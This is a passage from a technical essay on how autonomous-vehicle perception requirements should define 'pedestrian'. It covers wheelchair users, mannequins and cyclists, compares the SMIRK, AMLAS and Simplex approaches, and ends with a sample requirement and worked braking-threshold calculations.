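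A woman walking a bicycle is on foot and upright, so on an ordinary reading she is a pedestrian whom SMIRK must identify whatever her appearance. But the team excluded bicycles and other traffic from the domain, which allows no objects except a single pedestrian. If the bicycle puts her outside the domain, SMIRK can fail to identify her without breaking any requirement.

The text is also unclear about whether her box should include the bicycle. In the training and test data, a box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. If the bicycle isn't part of her, the correct box fits her alone, and the test would count a box around both as a false detection, as it would under the CityPersons rule. Borg and colleagues found this kind of result hard to explain even to their own team, because a car that braked for such a detection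 would be doing the right thing.

The requirements conflict over the mannequin. The top requirement forbids braking for it because it isn't a pedestrian, but the only requirement for rejecting false pedestrians applies to input that does not resemble the training data, and a mannequin resembles it closely. The detector and the familiarity check could therefore both meet their own requirements while the car violated the top one. If SMIRK followed the top requirement literally, it would also fail the official braking tests that use dummies.

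Borg and colleagues give an animal and a traffic cone as examples of things that might cause needless braking, and they tested only with plain solids. Their results therefore contain nothing about an object that looks human and isn't. (Every "person" in SMIRK's data is itself a computer-generated figure.)

### Where the wording came from

Borg and colleagues took much of this text from earlier work. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, wrote requirements for an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing in the United Kingdom by day. Four of them, all at the University of York, then helped to write *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a general method for building a safety case for a learned component.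 The guidance reuses the crossing as an example, and SMIRK follows its method step by step.

The wording changed little on the way, but its coverage changed a lot:

| Subject | Gauerhof and colleagues, 2020 | SMIRK, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the data | Of a type that may use crossings on UK roads | Of a type that may appear in the ODD |
| Variety | A "sufficient range" of pedestrians | All types in the ODD's population |
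| Balance | No class or feature under-represented | Fairness by gender and age |
| Where people cross | Only at the crossing | Anywhere, at any angle |

People in wheelchairs use British crossings, so under the 2020 text the data should include them. SMIRK's text has almost the same form, but its pedestrians come from the simulator's catalogue, which has no wheelchair users. The requirement therefore leaves them out, although no rule excludes them. The change to "all types" makes the requirement easier to check, as the team intended, but it also makes it easy to satisfy with eight simulated figures.

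The 2020 balance requirement is very demanding if taken literally. nuScenes has about 400 boxes around adults for every box around a wheelchair user, so a developer would have to collect or generate many more examples of wheelchair users. But Gauerhof and colleagues don't define which features are relevant, so a developer who left wheelchairs off the list of relevant features would not have to balance the data for them.

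The paper gives reasons for most of its numbers. A car must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, which is roughly the distance the paper estimates it needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. At the assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second, the car stops in three seconds, over 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the software 1.5 seconds to decide, although the paper doesn't divide the distance this way. The paper treats anyone within a metre of the crossing as intending to cross, and accepts that this will cause some unnecessary stops.

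They also assume that nobody crosses anywhere else. They say this is to keep the example concrete, but Uber's software shows the danger of making such an assumption on a real road. SMIRK's team dropped the assumption.

SMIRK's 93% target has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an example in AMLAS, where examples serve only to clarify the guidance. They then confirmed in trials that SMIRK could reach it. The trials show that the target is achievable, but not that missing 7% of pedestrians is acceptable.

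AMLAS comes closest to addressing who counts as a pedestrian when it describes how to turn a safety requirement into one a network can learn. Hawkins and colleagues say that engineers must translate complex real-world concepts into a suitable form, and their example is "identifying a pedestrian". The translated requirement, the 10% limit on the size of boxes, specifies how tightly a box must fit a pedestrian but leaves "pedestrian" undefined.

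AMLAS leaves that gap to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. A safety case built with the method explicitly assumes that the requirements given to the learned component are correct, and those engineers have to justify that assumption separately. This division of work is sensible as long as they know that defining "pedestrian" is their job. If they assume that the machine-learning team will define it in the labelling guide, a safety case can be complete in every part and still contain no decision about wheelchair users.

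### What to perceive, and how well

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, separate concept specifications from performance specifications, which requirements like SMIRK's combine. A concept specification describes what the system has to perceive. For pedestrians, it might list their pose, extent, movement and activity, along with factors that make them harder to perceive, such as clothing, lighting, crowds and how much of the body is hidden. A performance specification states from what distance, how quickly and with how much uncertainty the system must perceive these things, depending on the situation.

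They also offer a working definition, which covers anyone "within a road" who isn't riding and doesn't occupy a vehicle. It does better on the three cases than SMIRK's text:

- The woman walking a bicycle is a pedestrian, because she isn't riding it.
- The mannequin is not, because it isn't a person.
- The wheelchair user is one, provided that a wheelchair doesn't count as a vehicle.

The definition also includes someone lying in the road, whatever their pose. Its weak point is the phrase "within a road". If the road ends at the kerb, a person waiting there becomes a pedestrian only after stepping off, which is too late for a car that needs to predict whether they will. The definition is only an illustration in a short position paper, so expecting more of it would be unfair.

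The distinction between concept and performance specifications is most useful after a failure. If a car fails to detect a wheelchair user, the concept specification may have left her out. In that case the developers met requirements that were wrong, and the definition needs to change. Or the concept specification may have included her, but the performance specification set only an average for all pedestrians. A system can meet that average while failing to detect any wheelchair users, so they need a separate target. SMIRK's performance specification includes values as small as 50 centimetres, but its concept specification consists of only three "irrespective of" clauses and a catalogue.

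Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty in learned perception. The first is uncertainty about the concept. They expect it to spread to the training data, because developers who interpret "pedestrian" differently will choose different scenes to record and annotators will label them differently. They suggest measuring it by how often annotators disagree. Another source is the difference between training and real traffic. Here they too propose an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar input, but they would count how often such input occurs to measure how well the training data match the road. Under that approach, the construction worker would have been a reason to collect more images of construction workers.

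### A shared description, or a human yardstick

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, a position paper by Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, proposes describing the concepts of the domain explicitly. Their approach extracts a "universally accepted benchmark" for a concept that is hard to specify, such as "pedestrian", which developers can then compare with their dataset and trained model to find gaps.

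A universally accepted description of "pedestrian" could work well as a checklist. If it included people who use wheelchairs, push prams or carry loads, anyone comparing it with SMIRK's eight figures would see within minutes that all three groups were missing. Universal acceptance is harder to believe, because Arizona's statute, the European agreement of 1971 and Waymo's labelling rules all differ about who is a pedestrian. A description that everyone accepted would probably leave out the disputed cases. It would still expose the wheelchair gap, because laws mostly treat wheelchair users as pedestrians and the datasets are the exception.

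Engineers want a detector to give the same output when an image changes slightly, but nobody had systematically defined "slightly". In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) propose using studies of human perception to set the range of these changes, and they demonstrate the approach on an object detector.

As an illustration, suppose that researchers add more and more artificial fog to photographs of pedestrians until people can no longer recognise them reliably. If $g_t$ adds fog of density $t$, and $t_h$ is the density at which human viewers begin to fail, the requirement on the detector becomes

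$$F(g_t(I)) = F(I) \quad \text{for all } t \le t_h$$

SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians irrespective of size can't hold literally, since any pedestrian far enough away shrinks to a single pixel, so the team had to add a distance limit. A standard based on human performance would make "irrespective of" testable and give a reason for the limit.

For borderline road users, the usefulness of a standard based on human performance depends on the question. People easily recognise someone in a wheelchair as a person, so a detector that failed to do so would fall far short of the standard. Annotators disagree on whether a cyclist with one foot on the ground is a pedestrian or a rider, so their performance gives no correct answer to copy. Mannequins are difficult because people also mistake them for pedestrians at a distance. The method also tests changes to an image whose correct label is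 already known. Adding fog keeps that label, but replacing a standing man with one in a wheelchair produces a different image, which someone has to label before the test.

### What perception engineers say

Companies rarely publish requirements for the perception systems they sell, but some of their engineers have talked to researchers about writing them. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022, in seven group sessions of an hour and a half to two hours each. The participants included product owners, test engineers, safety engineers and data scientists. At least three researchers coded each transcript by theme, others checked the codes, and the team discussed the findings in a workshop with about 20 people, many of them interviewees.

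Scenarios and edge cases (rare or unforeseen situations) came up in six of the seven sessions. One engineer expected cars to meet situations that nobody had predicted and doubted that neural networks would handle them as well as human drivers do. Engineers also said that annotators find edge cases confusing and label them inconsistently, and that collecting enough real examples is difficult and sometimes dangerous. Another engineer wondered how to measure coverage of child pedestrians: "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" The engineer saw size in the image, surroundings and the child's own characteristics as possible ways to group children, but had no settled method for choosing among them. SMIRK has one boy in its catalogue, so it would lack this variety however many images of him it used.

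Many of the interviewees found it hard to derive requirements for data and annotation from requirements for the car. One interviewee could estimate how accurate the perception system had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the software works. Another said that their company defines many classes in advance, since it can't know which ones it will later want to combine. This precaution can save work, because developers can merge classes later, as they can with the wheelchair users in nuScenes, but they have to relabel a dataset that never recorded the difference.

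One engineer described using several sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If three detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, all three will miss the same person one time in a million. But the calculation fails for anyone the shared definition leaves out. Three detectors trained on labels that leave out wheelchair users have the same blind spot, and adding a fourth would not help, though adding an obstacle detector that doesn't depend on the class would.

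The study shows which problems engineers recognise, but not how common those problems are. The researchers recruited interviewees through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts, and the interviewees could not give actual targets because of confidentiality. Markus Borg, first author on the SMIRK paper, was also on this team, so the two sources are not fully independent. But the interviewees worked on commercial systems, and they described much the same difficulty that SMIRK's team had in a simulator.

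### Standards and newer work

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A detector that misses wheelchair users because nobody included them in its training has not malfunctioned, since it works as its developers built it. That hazard falls under ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". Borg and colleagues describe the SOTIF process, based on a draft of the standard. Developers identify the risks of the intended behaviour and the conditions that trigger them, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the result against known hazardous scenarios. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the car is to encounter those that remain.

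A wheelchair user on a crossing should be a known scenario for any team that has read the traffic code. Jutta Treviranus's friend Adam, who travels backwards, is probably an unknown scenario until somebody meets or reads about him. The process gives developers a reason to search for people like him and a place to record what they find. It lets each company decide what evidence to collect and how to argue that the evidence is enough.

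Another standard, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and Borg and colleagues expected that safety arguments would also have to comply with it. UL 4600 covers the safety of autonomous products as a whole. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using AMLAS without wider standards of this kind, because AMLAS covers only the learned component.

In 2025, researchers were still working out how to specify and demonstrate safety. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) caution that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit components that learn from data. In a German doctoral dissertation defended in December 2025, Feifel proposes a new engineering method for camera-based pedestrian detection, reasoning that a safety claim needs a structured argument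 and evidence that others can verify.

*A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025) examines how to trace requirements from the vehicle down to the learned component, using a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. One of the Swedish engineers also used lanes, which might seem easier to define than pedestrians, to illustrate how edge cases confuse annotators. Halfway through a lane change, it is unclear which lane the car is in, and where the road has double lines, annotators can't always tell which line is valid.

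## Deciding where a borderline case belongs

The word "pedestrian" covers four separate questions about a road user: whether there is a human body that a collision could injure, how the road user can move, what it is owed under traffic law, and whether it can direct traffic. The table answers each question for each case. Its legal column is based on the European agreement of 1971 and the rules of Arizona, California and Germany, so it may be wrong elsewhere.

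| Case | Human body there? | Likely movement | Legal standing | Directs traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | Yes | Walking pace, any direction | Pedestrian | No |
| Person pushing a bicycle or pram | Yes | Walking pace | Pedestrian | No |
| Cyclist waiting with one foot down | Yes | Still, then cycling speed | Cyclist | No |
| E-scooter rider | Yes | 20 km/h or more | Driver of a vehicle in California and Germany | No |
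| Wheelchair user | Yes | Varied, sometimes backwards | Usually a pedestrian | No |
| Child | Yes | Sudden starts, stops and falls | Pedestrian, owed extra care | No |
| Person lying in the road | Yes | None, until they get up | Unclear where the law requires "afoot" | No |
| Officer or flagger on duty | Yes | Mostly stands still | On foot, and drivers must obey | Yes |
| Person in a costume | Yes | Walking pace | Pedestrian | No |
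| Mannequin | No | None, except for test dummies | None | No |
| Picture of a person | No | Moves only with its surface | None | No |
| Reflection of a person | Not where it appears | Mirrors the real person | That of the real person | No |

A person in a costume meets the same criteria as an adult on foot and is therefore a pedestrian, though the costume is a problem for detectors. A mannequin differs from a person standing still only in that it can't be injured, which is why it has no legal protection. An e-scooter rider differs from an adult on foot in how they move and, in some places, in legal status. Of these cases, only an officer or flagger has authority over traffic.

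Nine of the twelve rows have "yes" in the column about the human body, and people rarely disagree about those nine once they can see clearly. Most disputes about who is a pedestrian concern the other columns. A requirement can therefore protect all nine without settling what to call them, and there are at least five ways to write it.

### A list of who is in and who is out

A developer can do as legislatures do and list the cases, counting people on foot, in wheelchairs and pushing bicycles as pedestrians and excluding mannequins and pictures. A list is easy to check, so an engineer would soon notice if it had no entry for wheelchair users, whereas SMIRK's requirements left them out without any rule that excluded them.

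In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) use the law to decide when two kinds of object need separate categories. They went through the German traffic regulations and noted what a driver must do about each kind of object. Objects that create exactly the same duties share a category. If one category carries all the duties of another plus extra ones, it goes below that category in a tree. Where several positions would fit, they choose between them based on the penalties for breaking the duties.

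The team derived 39 categories from the law alone. They added six for safety reasons, such as separating vulnerable road users from people in cars, and many more to give annotators recognisable names. nuScenes has 23 classes, and the team found that its categories and those of other datasets matched the legal ones poorly.

This gives every entry a checkable reason, which few labelling guides do. But the tree covers only one country's regulations, and it leaves out anything that changes from moment to moment, so it can't express when an officer's signal overrides a traffic light. A list also covers only the cases its writers thought of. *OpenAD* (2024), a benchmark built from real driving data, contains 206 categories of unusual objects, and other cities will have objects that fit none of them.

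### One broad class

A single class for all vulnerable road users removes most of the boundaries that annotators disagree about. A cyclist who dismounts stays in the class, and so does a scooter rider who falls.

The drawback is that the class is a poor guide to how a road user moves. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) calculate where a road user could be a few seconds later. They use a roughly circular area for a pedestrian, who can turn on the spot, and assume a fast walk of 2.8 metres a second. For a cyclist, who has to steer, they use a wedge, with a steering angle of up to 22.5 degrees to either side.

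In three seconds, a pedestrian could move up to 8.4 metres in any direction. An e-scooter rider travelling at 20 km/h could be 17 metres ahead in that time, but not 17 metres to the side. A single class that has to be safe for both needs a circle with a radius of 17 metres, which has four times the area of the circle needed for a pedestrian alone. Measuring speed reduces the problem for people who are already moving, but not for those about to set off.

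An average score for a broad class also obscures performance on small groups within it. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that adults dominate the pedestrian score in nuScenes, so the score is a poor measure of performance on children or police officers.

### Attributes in place of one class

With attributes, the system tracks an object under one identity and attaches separate estimates to it, such as "97% likely to be human, on a scooter, moving at 5 metres a second, not directing traffic". This fits the table best, because each column becomes an estimate that can change without affecting the others. Huang and colleagues sort some things this way in their survey, listing pedestrians and riders by category but putting the gestures of traffic police under "status or condition", together with the state of traffic lights. That seems right, since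 an officer's gestures can change while her identity stays the same.

The main drawback is the extra labelling and testing. Two answers for the human body, four kinds of movement, three kinds of legal standing and two answers for authority make 48 combinations, most of them rare or impossible. Annotators also need more time, as they did when the KITTI relabelling split one question into two.

### A hierarchy that falls back to "person"

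Software can also keep its specific classes and retreat to a broader one when it is unsure. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of a Labrador. A classifier that is sure it shows a dog but unsure of the breed would normally have to reject the image, whereas a hierarchical one can answer "dog". *Confident AI* (2022) describes a method that moves a label up the hierarchy, one step at a time, until the confidence is high enough. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the probability of a broad class is the sum over its members:

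$$P(\text{person}) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{person}} p_k$$

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 35% to a walker, 30% to an e-scooter rider, 20% to a wheelchair user and 15% to a post. No single label reaches 50%, but the broader label "person" covers the first three and has 85%. Replacing a label with a broader one that includes it never makes a correct label wrong, and it can fix an error. If the software mistakes a wheelchair user for a walker, "person" is still right.

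Peri and colleagues tested whether a hierarchy helps detectors learn. They trained detectors to give each object three labels at once: a specific one such as "child", a broad one such as "pedestrian", and "object". Each label got its own yes-or-no score, so "child" and "pedestrian" did not compete for the same probability. The table shows average precision, here out of 100, for successive versions of CenterPoint, a lidar detector:

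| Version | Adult | Child | Construction worker | Stroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 0.1 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| One shared output stage for all classes | 86.3 | 0.1 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Three levels of label added | 86.9 | 0.1 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| Camera check added | 86.6 | 5.3 | 35.8 | 31.6 |

The hierarchy helped a little with workers and strollers and not at all with children. Most of the gain for strollers came from the camera check, which discards a lidar detection unless a camera detector has reported something nearby. That makes sense for a benchmark score, but in a car it could discard the detection of a real person whom the camera had missed.

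The experiment also doesn't test the fallback, because the team ignored the broad labels when it measured the results. The team also tried a more lenient score, which didn't count a "child" report as an error if the object was an adult or another kind of pedestrian. The score for children then rose from 5.3 to 15.2. Peri and colleagues conclude that detectors often find rare road users but misname them. However, a child whom the detector reports only as an adult still counts as missed under the lenient score. A safety engineer would want to know how many children the detector reported as a person under any label.

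*Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) warns that errors can accumulate when software works down a hierarchy from the top, as they do in the steps for obeying an officer. It also warns that a class may belong under two parents, as an e-scooter rider does under "person" and "driver of a vehicle".

Falling back to a more general class can also remove a duty the car owes. If the car treats an officer only as a person, it still protects her but no longer has a reason to obey her. Mori and colleagues looked for legal categories that software could safely assume when in doubt, and found only two. They also note that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. The distance between two classes in a tree can't reflect this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

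### A duty to avoid every obstacle

The last option leaves out classes altogether. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, argue that avoiding a collision does not require them. If $O_i$ is the area that obstacle $i$ occupies, the car's position $x_t$ at every moment must satisfy

$$x_t \notin O_1 \cup O_2 \cup \dots \cup O_M$$

and the combined area is the same whichever obstacle is a person and whichever is a post. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) reduces the necessary information to two facts: how far away the obstacle is, and which line on the road it makes unsafe to cross.

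Software that needs only these facts can be simple enough to verify mathematically. Bansal and colleagues analysed an existing method that groups lidar points by their geometry, without a neural network. Under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge ax + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the lidar. With made-up values of $a = 0.01$ and $b = 5$ centimetres, the method is certain to detect a toddler 85 centimetres tall from 80 metres, and an adult lying down, 30 centimetres high, from 25 metres. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within 25 metres from about 56 km/h. That becomes its speed limit wherever someone might be lying in the road. No detector described so far offers a guarantee like this for a person lying down.

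The argument has a gap, because obstacles move. The car needs the areas $O_i$ a few seconds ahead, and these are unknown for a person waiting at the kerb. Bansal and colleagues accept that an obstacle's class helps with prediction and planning. The safety software also has only one response, a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this makes the car overcautious even when its main software has made no mistake.

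The sensors also limit the guarantee. The lidar in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* sits 2.18 metres above the road, and its nearest return comes from 6.7 metres away. If its lowest beam meets the road there, a person lying within about 5.8 metres of the sensor is below every beam. A rule for moving off beside someone who has fallen therefore needs other sensors mounted lower.

Networks can also learn to detect objects without naming them. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) describes a detector trained without category labels, so that it learned only whether something was an object. Unfamiliar objects remain difficult for detectors trained on fixed classes. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes two typical failures, missing the object and confidently giving it a familiar label.

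*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) reports how often a small detector on board a simulated car flagged its output as uncertain, so that a larger model elsewhere could take over. The detector's recall was 0.89 for familiar objects and 0.61 for unfamiliar ones, so it failed to flag 39% of the unfamiliar objects. A different threshold would have flagged more of them but also raised more false alarms about familiar objects. *Opportunistic Collaborative Planning with Large Vision Model Guided Control* (2025), which reports the same figures, describes the data as 49 categories of object from the CARLA simulator. The published examples are bins and vending machines, so the figures are only a rough guide to how such a detector would handle unusual people.

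### Counting the errors that matter

The error rates in a requirement usually give every person equal weight, however the requirement defines a person. Suppose ten people are in view of a car, nine on the pavement and one about to step in front of it. A detector that misses only the person about to step out has a recall of 90%, the same as a detector that misses only one of the people on the pavement. If the person about to step out has a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.1, recall becomes 47% for the first detector and 95% for the second.

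Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, built a measure of this kind. Their weights depend on how far away an object is, how close its path will come to the car's, and how soon. They applied the measure to nine detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the top detector differed from the one in the usual ranking. They also weight precision, because a detector can reach a high recall by reporting people everywhere.

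The weights need to be chosen carefully. A common choice is time to collision, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are. It can therefore miss somebody waiting at the kerb, who is not on a collision course until they step off. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that, with a limit of three seconds, it identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical in their dataset, although 99% of those it identified were correct. Their own measure, which allows for a change of direction, identified 45%, and 96% of those it identified were correct. Part of this advantage comes from the dataset, which is synthetic and was labelled using two formulas, one of which uses a circle similar to the one in their measure. Even so, time to collision with a three-second limit missed too many critical pedestrians to be the basis for a safety requirement.

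Developers can use weights in training as well. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) changed the penalty that a network receives for its errors. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer and $\kappa$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much danger the pedestrian is in, the penalty is

$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^{2-\kappa}\,\log p$$

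For a person in no danger, $\kappa$ is 0 and the usual formula applies. At $p = 0.6$, a person in the greatest danger counts two and a half times as much as a person in no danger.

Lyssenko and colleagues defined critical pedestrians as those within 20 metres whom the car could hit in under 1.7 seconds. Recall for this group rose from 0.881 to 0.906 with one detector and from 0.918 to 0.950 with another, while overall precision hardly changed. The group had only 159 pedestrians, so each detector found only four or five more, too few to rule out chance. In a further test, weights based on distance alone did about as well, which is useful because distance is easier to calculate. The team left the danger from false detections to later work.

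### How sure must the car be?

A requirement also has to fix how probable it must be that something is a person before the car treats it as one. Suppose that missing a person costs $R$ times as much as a needless stop, and let $p$ be the probability that the object is a person. As with an officer's signal to stop, stopping is the better choice when the expected cost of driving on is higher:

$$pR > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

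| Cost of a missed person, in needless stops | Treat as a person above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

At $R = 1{,}000$, the car should treat an object as a person even if 998 out of 1,000 such objects turn out to be something else. Many detectors report only objects that score above a much higher confidence threshold. The low threshold matters most for unusual road users. If a network assigns a 95% probability of being a person to a typical walker and 20% to a woman in a wheelchair, a 50% threshold excludes her, while a 0.1% threshold keeps her. A low threshold can't help if the network doesn't draw a box around her.

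The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. A score of 0.1% is correct only if one in a thousand objects with that score is a person. About 10,000 such objects would then include ten people on average, which is enough to check the score to within roughly a factor of two.

### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation treats a needless stop as a small, fixed harm, but a car that brakes hard can cause a rear-end crash. If the delay from a stop counts as 1 unit of harm, a rear-end crash counts as 100, and 2% of hard stops cause one, then a hard stop causes 3 units of harm on average. If missing a person still counts as 1,000 units, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and it would be higher in dense, fast traffic.

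A car can also do something between stopping and driving on. Suppose that slowing gently costs half a unit and prevents half the expected harm. It is then worthwhile above

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 500} \approx 0.1\%$$

Braking hard instead prevents the other half of the harm, for 2.5 units more, so it is worth the extra cost only above

$$\frac{2.5}{2.5 + 500} \approx 0.5\%$$

Between these two values, the car should slow down and look again. (All the costs are invented; a real hazard analysis would have to supply them.)

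The rule considers each encounter separately, which goes wrong at a billboard. Suppose that the printed figure on it scores 0.6% every time, and that 200 robotaxis from one company pass it each day. Every one of them brakes hard, day after day, for the same picture. The errors aren't independent, so the company can learn from them. If only 1% of real people would still be standing in the same place and pose a day later, finding the figure there again cuts the probability to

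$$\frac{0.006 \times 0.01}{0.006 \times 0.01 + 0.994} \approx 0.006\%$$

which is below both thresholds. The company should attach this lower probability to the printed figure and not to the place, because a real person may stand in front of it.

Frequent false alarms also lead developers to suppress them. If a car passes 200 objects in a kilometre and 1% of them score above the threshold, it slows down unnecessarily twice per kilometre. Passengers complain, and developers raise the threshold or add a delay. Uber introduced action suppression in response to false alarms. The formula does not account for this pressure, so a requirement that sets a low threshold should also limit false alarms and restrict how developers may reduce them.

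### A sample requirement

The five ways of writing a requirement can be combined. The draft below uses the duty to avoid obstacles as a minimum, attributes for everything beyond that minimum, and a list to decide which road users to include in testing. It applies to a driverless car on city streets at up to 50 km/h. The draft is not taken from any standard, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. A person is any living human outside an enclosed vehicle, whatever their size, posture, clothing or means of travel.
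2. For each object that it tracks, the system shall estimate the probability that the object is a person, its speed and direction from measured movement, and the probability that it is directing traffic.
3. The car shall avoid every solid object taller than 10 centimetres, whatever its class.
4. If an object could enter the car's path, the car shall slow gently when the probability that it is a person exceeds 0.1%, and brake as hard as necessary when it exceeds 0.5%.
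5. While an object's class is uncertain or changing, the system shall keep its past positions and allow for the movement of every class that remains plausible. The car shall not delay braking until the class settles.
6. If a person close to the car, or someone who has ordered it to stop, disappears from view, the car shall act as if the person or the order were still there until it has evidence otherwise. It shall obey an order to go only when it is at least 98% sure that the order is valid and meant for it.
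7. From 50 metres, the system shall miss no more than 1% of clearly visible people in each of these groups, with 95% confidence: adults on foot; children; people pushing or carrying large objects; cyclists; riders of scooters and similar devices; wheelchair users; people sitting or lying down; police officers and road workers; people in costume. The developer shall set and report a separate target for partly hidden people in each group.
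8. The car shall brake hard without cause no more than once in 10,000 kilometres. A developer who exceeds this limit shall improve the detection or lower the car's speed, and shall not delay or weaken its braking.

The 50 metres in clause 7 is enough for a car at 50 km/h to stop, since one second of reaction time and comfortable braking at 3 metres per second squared take 46 metres. The draft still lacks the timing limit that Czarnecki and Salay ask for, which would set how quickly the system must detect someone who steps out from behind a van.

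Meeting the target for each group requires testing on about 300 different people with no misses, or about 470 with one miss, so the nine groups need at least 2,700 people. Existing datasets contain far too few wheelchair users for this, and a company would have to collect most of the test data itself.

### Five cases under the draft

**A woman pushes a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.** Her label may keep switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", as Elaine Herzberg's did in Tempe. Under clause 5, the system keeps her past positions through these changes and uses them to predict that she will reach the car's lane. While the label is "bicycle", the probability that she is a person should stay far above 0.5%, since a moving bicycle nearly always has a person with it. If the label "vehicle" or "other" lowers that probability, the car must still avoid her as a solid object.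 It doesn't matter whether her bounding box includes the bicycle, since the car must not hit the bicycle either.

**An e-scooter rider falls beside a stationary car.** If the system can't tell whether the moving rider is on a scooter or on foot, it allows for both a scooter's speed and a walker's sudden turn. After the fall, the rider is still a person under clause 1. If the sensors lose the rider, the car must stay still under clause 6. The draft doesn't define "close to the car", so a developer would have to set the distance by measuring the blind areas around the vehicle.

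**A man crosses the road in a wheelchair, pushing himself backwards with his feet.** He is a person, and clause 2 requires the system to determine his direction from his measured movement, so the way he faces can't mislead it. But meeting the target for his group is little evidence that the system handles him correctly, unless the developer deliberately looks for people who move in unusual ways.

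If an officer stops the car and a passing bus then hides the officer, the order remains in force while the bus blocks the view. If the officer has gone when the view clears, and nobody else is controlling the junction, the car has enough evidence to follow the traffic lights again. But if a lorry parks in the way, the draft provides no way to end the wait, so it needs another clause on help from remote staff.

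A bus shelter has a life-size photograph of a woman on it. The car assigns a 0.3% probability that she is a living human, so it slows gently each time it passes. Clause 8 limits only hard braking, so a car could slow down for every advertisement in the city and still comply. The draft needs a second limit, on needless slowing, and the billboard calculation offers a safe way to meet it.

### Driving models without classes

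Much of this assumes that the software keeps a list of objects. In 2025 and 2026, however, developers have increasingly worked on end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns sensor data into a planned path. Motional's Sun described the company's work towards such a system in 2025. A purely end-to-end model may never calculate the probability that something is a person, in which case clauses 2 and 4 could not be applied.

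A network could learn to give wheelchair users room from recordings of human drivers who did so, without anyone writing a definition of a pedestrian or drawing boxes around people in the images. This would avoid many of the failures in labelling guides. But if wheelchair users are as rare in the recordings as in the labelled datasets, the network will have few examples of drivers responding to them.

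The definition is still necessary for testing. Someone has to decide that wheelchair users belong in the test, find or stage scenes that include them, and count the failures separately. The developer also has to specify in the safety case which people the car is claimed to be safe for. The developer can rewrite the targets to measure the car's behaviour, so that "miss no more than 1% of wheelchair users" becomes "fail to give way to no more than 1% of wheelchair users". Clause 5 can become a test in which a cyclist dismounts and the car's planned path must not suddenly move closer to her.

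Testing a car's behaviour takes more work than testing its detector. Engineers can test a detector overnight on a recording of 300 people and repeat the test after every update, but testing behaviour in 300 encounters requires 300 drives or a validated simulator. The results can also mislead, because a car may appear to stop for a wheelchair user when it stopped only because the car ahead did. One way to check is to run the same scene with and without her and see whether the planned path changes when it should.

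The duty to avoid obstacles carries over most easily. The design in *Synergistic Simplex* works with any software that proposes actions. A separate safety layer checks each proposed action against the obstacles it has detected. If the action is unsafe, the layer returns its constraints and requests another. If that also fails, the layer takes over with an action it has verified as safe. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints, as long as the checks are sound, the car starts in a safe state and the safety layer operates within its stated limits.

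That proof covers a person who is already an obstacle. Whether the car slows for a child at the kerb still depends on the end-to-end model, so its developers need to test it with children. They could also train it to output, along with its planned path, the probability that each nearby object is a person. This would make clauses 2 and 4 testable again, but only if the path depends on that probability, because a model could identify a child correctly and still plan the same path as if nobody were there.
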